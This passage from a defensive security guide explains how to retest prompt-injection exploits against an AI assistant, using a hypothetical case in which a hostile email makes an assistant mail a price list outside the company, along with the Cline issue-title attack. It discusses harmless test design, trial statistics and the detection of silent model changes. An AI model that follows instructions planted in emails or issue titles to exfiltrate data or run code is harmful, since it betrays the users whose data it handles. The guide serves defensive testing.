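Suppose there is a 70% chance that the copy is faithful (f) and a 35% chance that the attack succeeds on each trial in a faithful copy (s). The probability of 20 failures is then about 30%, and nearly all of that comes from the chance that the copy is wrong. The likelihood ratio for injection is therefore 0.3, even against an explanation that predicts 20 failures with certainty. Investigators who had put the odds of injection at 9 to 1 should lower them only to 2.7 to 1. Improving the copy would change these odds more than running further trials, which would hardly affect them.

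If the payload's true success rate is only 5%, the probability of 20 failures rises to about 55%, so the small number of trials also matters in that case.

Khan's replay on a mirror of Cline's repository succeeded, but it supports only limited conclusions. The public workflow file contained the prompt, the list of permitted tools and the exact model name, so he could reproduce much of the system. He used his own Anthropic API key and changed only the logging in the workflow.

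Every attempt succeeded, but Khan doesn't say how many there were, so the success rate is hard to judge. Three successes in three trials would give a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 100%, while ten in ten would give 69% to 100%. He also doesn't report a control without the instruction, but this matters less because Claude would have had little reason to install that package otherwise.

The test shows that an issue title of this kind could make Claude run an attacker's code in Cline's workflow, but not that the title of issue #8904 did so on 28 January. Khan used his own title and reproduced only the first step of the attack, not the theft of the publishing credentials.

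A closer replay would use the original title from GH Archive, the repository as it stood that night and a harmless substitute for the attacker's package. It would also need the right version of the software that connected Claude to GitHub. The workflow referred to that software only as "v1", a label its developer can move to newer code, so a copy built later may behave differently even if the workflow file is identical.

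## Testing whether a known exploit still works on the live system

After Dana's company patches its assistant, it needs a retest to find out whether the hostile email still works. In a retest, testers send a harmless version of the attack to the live assistant. A replay can't show whether the patch worked, because it runs in a copy of the system as it was on the morning of the theft. A single success in the retest proves that the assistant is still vulnerable. Failures are harder to interpret, because the payload may never have reached the model, or the testers may have stopped too soon.

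### Setting up a harmless test

Testers should first get written authorization that lists the testers, the accounts, the dates, the text they will send and the person who can stop the test. The owner of every system the test touches has to agree, and these owners may include the mail host and the model's provider. Later investigators can also use the document to avoid mistaking traces of the test for a second attack.

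The testers then create a mailbox with the same role and settings as Dana's and fill it with fake emails and a fake price list. The test account should have the same kinds of permissions as hers, but only over dummy files. If they used Dana's own account, a test that went wrong could send out real prices.

The test email should keep the payload's original wording, formatting and position. Testers change only the file and the destination, using the dummy list and a mailbox on an outside domain that the company owns. An address inside the company would be safer, but the assistant might treat a colleague's address differently from a stranger's. Each trial gets its own address so that testers can tell which trial caused any message that arrives. The attackers that Wiz observed used unique callback names in the same way.

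A milder action, such as adding a certain word to the summary, could show that the model follows text in an email, but not that the assistant would open a file and send it to a stranger.

The email also has to arrive by the original route, from an outside account and through the company's mail filter. Pasting the payload into the chat window doesn't test that route. Shah tested commercial injection filters on 32 hidden commands from his cloud logs. Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none, but both caught the same commands once he removed the log formatting. A tester who pasted in the bare commands would have wrongly concluded that the filter stopped the attack.

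Before the first trial, testers need to confirm that they would notice a success. They can log in to the test account and ask the assistant to send the dummy list to a test address. If the fix now prevents the assistant from doing this, they can send the message by hand from the same mailbox. If the message doesn't arrive, or the monitoring misses it, failed trials won't show that the exploit has stopped working. Testers can also send a few emails that contain a test address but no instruction, to check that nothing else, such as an automatic reply, writes to that address.

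The company should record the test in full, even if it normally keeps only metadata. Since all the test data are invented, the privacy objection to storing text doesn't apply. The record should include the context window, the response, every tool call and filter decision, the time, the account, and the versions of the model, system prompt and software. Testers should also run some trials with the extra logging turned off. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug in its servers that behaved differently when debugging tools were on.

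### Where the attack stopped

A tester who watches only the outside mailbox learns whether the attack succeeded, but not why it failed. With the full record, testers can sort the trials by how far the attack got.

| Outcome | Evidence in the record | What it shows about the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Content not retrieved | The log of `read_mail` doesn't include the test email | Nothing, unless the fix was meant to keep such emails from the assistant |
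| Filtered | The assistant retrieved the email, but the payload is missing from the context window | The filter stops this text on this route; the trial did not test the model |
| Ignored by the model | The payload is in the context window, but the model made no matching tool call | The model resisted once and may follow the payload next time |
| Tool call attempted but blocked | The model requested `send_mail` with the test address, and the application or user refused | The model still follows the payload, but another safeguard prevented the effect |
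| Effect produced | The dummy list arrives at the test address | The exploit still works |

A blocked tool call can be the best evidence that a fix works. Suppose the company changed the application to block file attachments in messages to outside addresses. Ordinary code enforces that rule, so it should hold whatever instructions the email contains, and a blocked call shows it working during an attack. If the model doesn't follow the payload, the trial doesn't test the rule. Testers can then check it separately by asking the assistant to send a file to an outside address. A block that depends on the user clicking "no" is weaker, because another user may click "yes".

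A blocked call shows that the model still obeys text in emails, but that a rule now stops the assistant from sending files to strangers. The company has fixed the cause of the incident if that cause was the assistant's freedom to send those files, but not if it was the model's tendency to obey emails. A payload could still misuse a tool that has no such rule.

Testers should read the model's tool calls, not just search for the marker. Shah saw Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise a payload as suspicious, remove the outside web address from the command, and run the rest. If the marker had been in that address, a tester searching only for the marker would have counted the attack as failed. A warning in the model's answer doesn't prove the system is safe either. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 detected the injection in 128 of 160 trials but still issued a dangerous command in 25.

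*SkillSecurer* (2026) tested patches for agent skills, which are sets of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Attacks worked in 13 of 30 runs before patching and in 3 of 30 afterwards. In one of the three, the patch told the agent to show a risk warning and wait for the user's consent, but the model ran the script immediately. In the other two, the patch put a prohibition in the skill's troubleshooting section, but the models went straight to publishing without reaching it. All three patches relied on the model reading and obeying an instruction, whereas a check in the code that ran the script would not have.

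### What zero successes can rule out

If none of n independent trials succeeds, the payload's true success rate is probably low but need not be zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which n failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column of the table gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts if the true rate equals the upper limit.

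| Trials, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |

Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a payload that works about one time in seven. Excluding a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a success. Low rates matter because an attacker can easily send many emails. At a success rate of 5%, an attacker who sends the payload to 100 assistants has a 99.4% chance of at least one theft.

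This limit is one-sided, but the replay intervals were two-sided. Shah's two-sided interval for 0 successes in 160 trials ends at 2.3%, while the formula here gives 1.9%. Either is acceptable if the report states which one it uses.

Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem, because some flaws appear only when events happen in a certain order. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) therefore runs each exploit ten times against a patched program and rejects the patch if any run causes a vulnerability-related crash. Ten runs are a stricter test than one, but a prompt injection that succeeds 5% of the time would still fail all ten about 60% of the time and appear fixed.

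Running 299 trials would cost about $13 if each used as many tokens as Dana's original session, which had 19,688 input tokens and 265 output tokens. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the price of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Delivering 299 nearly identical emails without the mail filter starting to reject them would be harder. The company could run a few dozen trials by the full route and the rest in an updated copy of the system.

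Only trials that reach the model count when calculating the upper limit on the exploit's success rate against it. If testers send 20 emails, the mail filter stops eight, and the exploit fails in the other 12, the upper limit is 22.1%, rather than the 13.9% that 20 failures at the model would give.

### Comparing results before and after a fix

Suppose the payload worked in 7 of 20 trials before the fix and in none of 20 after it. The split is the same as in the replay with and without the email, so if the fix had made no difference, its probability would again be about 1 in 240. Fisher's exact test, which gives that figure, divides the number of ways to place all seven successes among the 20 earlier trials by the number of ways to place them among all 40:

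P = C(20, 7) / C(40, 7) = 77,520 / 18,643,560 ≈ 0.0042

This probability doubles to 0.83% if the testers would also have reported an increase. The success rate has almost certainly fallen, but it could still be as high as 13.9%, because Fisher's test shows only that the two rates differ.

The test is much less useful for a payload that rarely worked. If a payload succeeded in 3 of 20 runs before the fix and none of 20 after, the probability that all three successes would fall before the fix by chance is 11.5%. With only one success before the fix, it is 50%. A payload that never worked before the fix can't provide evidence that the fix helped. In *SkillSecurer*, one of the five skills had no successful attacks in six runs either before or after its patch, so those runs didn't test the patch.

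The two sets of trials also have to come from the same system. If the seven successes came from the copy used for the replay and the 20 failures from the live assistant, an error in the copy could explain the difference. The company can avoid this by also installing the fix in the copy and alternating trials of the old and new versions there. Alternating also protects against a change at the provider, because the change would affect both versions.

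### What can undermine a retest

A provider's fix can take weeks to reach every customer. Anthropic's postmortem describes an error that sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers from 5 August 2025. The company deployed a fix on 4 September but finished the rollout to its own platform and Google Cloud only by 16 September, and to Amazon Bedrock by 18 September. A customer who retested on 10 September could not have assumed that the result applied to everyone. The error lowered the quality of answers and was unrelated to prompt injection, but a security fix could spread just as unevenly.

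The share of requests sent to the wrong servers also changed, from 0.8% at first to 16% in the worst hour. If a payload always worked on those servers and never on others, 20 independent trials would fail to reproduce the exploit 85% of the time at a 0.8% share and 3% of the time at 16%.

The test account may also differ from Dana's. It may be in another region, have a different licence, or belong to a group that received a new feature earlier. Unlike Dana's, it starts with no saved memories. Testers can reduce these differences by using several test accounts, including one created before the incident.

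Caches can mislead testers about whether the system has changed. A search index may still contain a deleted document, and an application that saves its answers may return the first trial's summary in every later trial. Testers should check that each trial made a new call to the model.

The formula for the upper limit assumes that trials are independent, which may not be true on a live system, and testers may not notice. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. If 20 trials went to only four servers, and every trial on the same server gave the same result, the company would have only four independent results and its upper limit would be 53%. Testers should start a new session for each trial, clear the assistant's memory, and spread the trials over several days and accounts.

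### Detecting a silent change of model

The payload may have stopped working because the provider changed the model rather than because of the company's fix. If so, another change could bring the weakness back. A fingerprint field, where the provider offers one, can help the company detect model changes. Otherwise, the company can compare the model's answers to a fixed set of questions on two dates.

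Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The user collects two sets of answers, A and B, to the same prompts. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then averages these counts:

distance = average within A + average within B − 2 × average between A and B

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. The user can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate the distance each time to find out how large a distance chance could produce.

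With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and up to 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantization and watermarking, which marks a model's output so that others can identify it later. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published models. Each check cost less than a dollar.

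*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power stayed below 20% for smaller models and was often near 5%, about the rate of false alarms. It also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, so an alarm may mean only that the provider changed its servers. If the model's weights are public, the company can run its own reference copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses such a copy to generate several answers to each prompt, then checks where the service's answer ranks among them.

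More recent methods are cheap enough to run continuously. Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities over time. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of additional training. They then monitored 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details.

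The 37 changes average 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, there would be a 19% chance of at least one during a 90-day gap between an incident and a retest. The rate varied widely, and the researchers found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints but 2.2 a year at Fireworks. Nobody confirmed the changes, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

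*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using only the text of the answers. The method uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, so the answer varies between runs even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that the answer stops varying. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, usually with five such prompts, and collected three answers a day to each prompt. They found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, which on 29 January had begun redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a larger, newer one. A company that retested an exploit after that date using the old model's name would have been testing a different model.

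Miao and colleagues ask the model to choose at random from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have stable preferences when they do this, so the counts of each answer act as a fingerprint. A chi-squared test compares the counts for each of the five questions, and another formula combines the results so that one strong difference is not averaged away.

| Method | What the company needs | Result | Main weakness for a retest |
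|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens in long answers (Gao and colleagues) | About 250 answers from each date | 77.4% median power | Different server software can cause false alarms |
| Log probabilities of one token (Chauvin and colleagues) | A service that returns log probabilities | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints | Most services don't return them |
| Tied first tokens (Chauvin and colleagues) | Prompts found before the change | 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints | Fails if the service hides the model's reasoning |
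| Choices from a short list (Miao and colleagues) | 5,000 stored answers, then 250 for each check | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models | A changed setting can look like a changed model |

The last weakness needs particular care after a patch. Miao and colleagues tried 26 changes to the system prompt and settings without changing the model. Even adding a neutral system prompt or slightly changing the temperature often triggered the test on some models. For GPT-6 Sol, the larger changes triggered it every time. A company that has just edited its assistant's system prompt should therefore send the questions directly to the provider, with the same settings as before, instead of through the assistant.

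All of these comparisons across time need answers from before the change, which investigators can't collect later, so it makes sense to collect them on the day the company discovers an incident. For the four models in the cost estimate, 5,000 stored answers cost between $0.06 and $0.96. A later alarm would warn the company that its earlier retest no longer applies, though it would not show whether the payload works better or worse on the changed model.

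### A failed text and a closed weakness

Repeated trials can support the finding that one email, sent by one route to one version of the system, no longer works. Even 299 failures with Dana's email can't establish that the weakness is closed, because that finding also covers emails that nobody has written yet, and reworded attacks can succeed where the original fails.

*PatchBench* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ordinary software. It accepts a patch only if a set of variants of the original exploit all fail to trigger the flaw and the program still handles harmless inputs correctly. The variants make it harder for a patch to pass by blocking a single input, although they cover only part of what an attacker could try. Harmless inputs matter for an assistant too, because a filter that discards every email containing the word "send" would pass the retest but make the assistant useless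 for a purchasing department.

The best evidence that a weakness is closed comes from the system's design. If Dana's company removes the assistant's ability to send mail, no email can make it use `send_mail`, and the company needs only a few tests to confirm that the change took effect. It should still look for other ways data could leave the system, such as a tool that opens web pages. Cline closed its weakness this way by deleting the triage workflow, though that couldn't undo the earlier theft of its credential.

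The report should distinguish findings about a particular attack text from findings about the underlying weakness. Repeated trials can support a statement such as "In 299 trials between 3 and 7 June, the assistant never followed this email." To state that "The assistant can no longer send files outside the company," the report needs evidence from the code and permissions. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros checked Copilot's audit fix with a single prompt, so its finding was only about that prompt.

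### Rerunning old exploits after every change

A regression suite is a set of tests that developers rerun after each change to check that old faults have not returned. For an assistant, it contains harmless versions of past exploits and ordinary requests that should still work. The company should run it after any change to the model, system prompt, tools, permissions or filters. A hosted model can change without notice, so the company should also run the suite on a schedule.

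Retesting needs the most trials after a model upgrade, because the new model may be more resistant to most payloads and less resistant to a few. It also needs a full run after a tool is added, since the tool may let an old payload cause harm in a new way. If the assistant could previously only read mail, a payload it followed harmlessly might become dangerous once it gains `send_mail`.

The more trials the suite runs, the lower the success rate it can reliably detect. If an exploit's success rate has risen from zero to 10%, 20 trials have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. If the rate has risen to only 2%, the chance is 33%. Ten weekly runs of 20 trials would raise that chance to 98%, but the company can pool the runs only if the system stayed the same throughout.

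If the exploit works even once, the release should stop until someone has examined that result. If the company decides to tolerate a small number of successes, it should set that number in advance. Otherwise, people who want to release the new version will be tempted to explain away each success as a fluke.

Developers can also unintentionally overfit a filter to the suite by adjusting it until every test passes. The company should therefore withhold some of the test texts from the people who build the filter. It should store all of the texts where the live assistant can't search, because the assistant could retrieve an old payload from a shared folder and follow its instructions.

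### What a retest shows about the date of the incident

A successful retest shows that the exploit worked on the day of the test. It is evidence that the exploit worked on the day of the incident only if the relevant parts of the system were the same on both days. Suppose the assistant sent out Dana's price list on 13 April, and a retest on 1 May succeeded in 6 of 20 trials. If the company's records show no change to the prompt, tools or filters between those dates, and daily checks found no change in the model, the same email could very probably have worked on 13 April. If the company replaced the model on 20 April, the retest is much weaker evidence.

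A failed retest in June is weak evidence about whether the exploit worked in April, because the company has since installed a fix. The provider may also have changed the model. Old results from a regression suite are more useful, because each one records how a particular version behaved on a particular day. If the exploit worked on 10 April and again on 17 April, with no recorded change in between, those results would be better evidence about 13 April than any test the company could run now.

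Retests can narrow the possible dates of a theft but can't identify the exact date. Suppose the company has lost its mail server's records and knows only that a competitor got the prices. The hostile email arrived on 12 April, and on 20 May the company removed the assistant's ability to send files outside the company. If that email caused the theft through `send_mail`, the theft happened between those dates. A successful retest on 1 May shows that the assistant was vulnerable during that period, but it doesn't make a theft on that day more likely than one on 13 April. The exploit may also have worked for months before the first successful retest.
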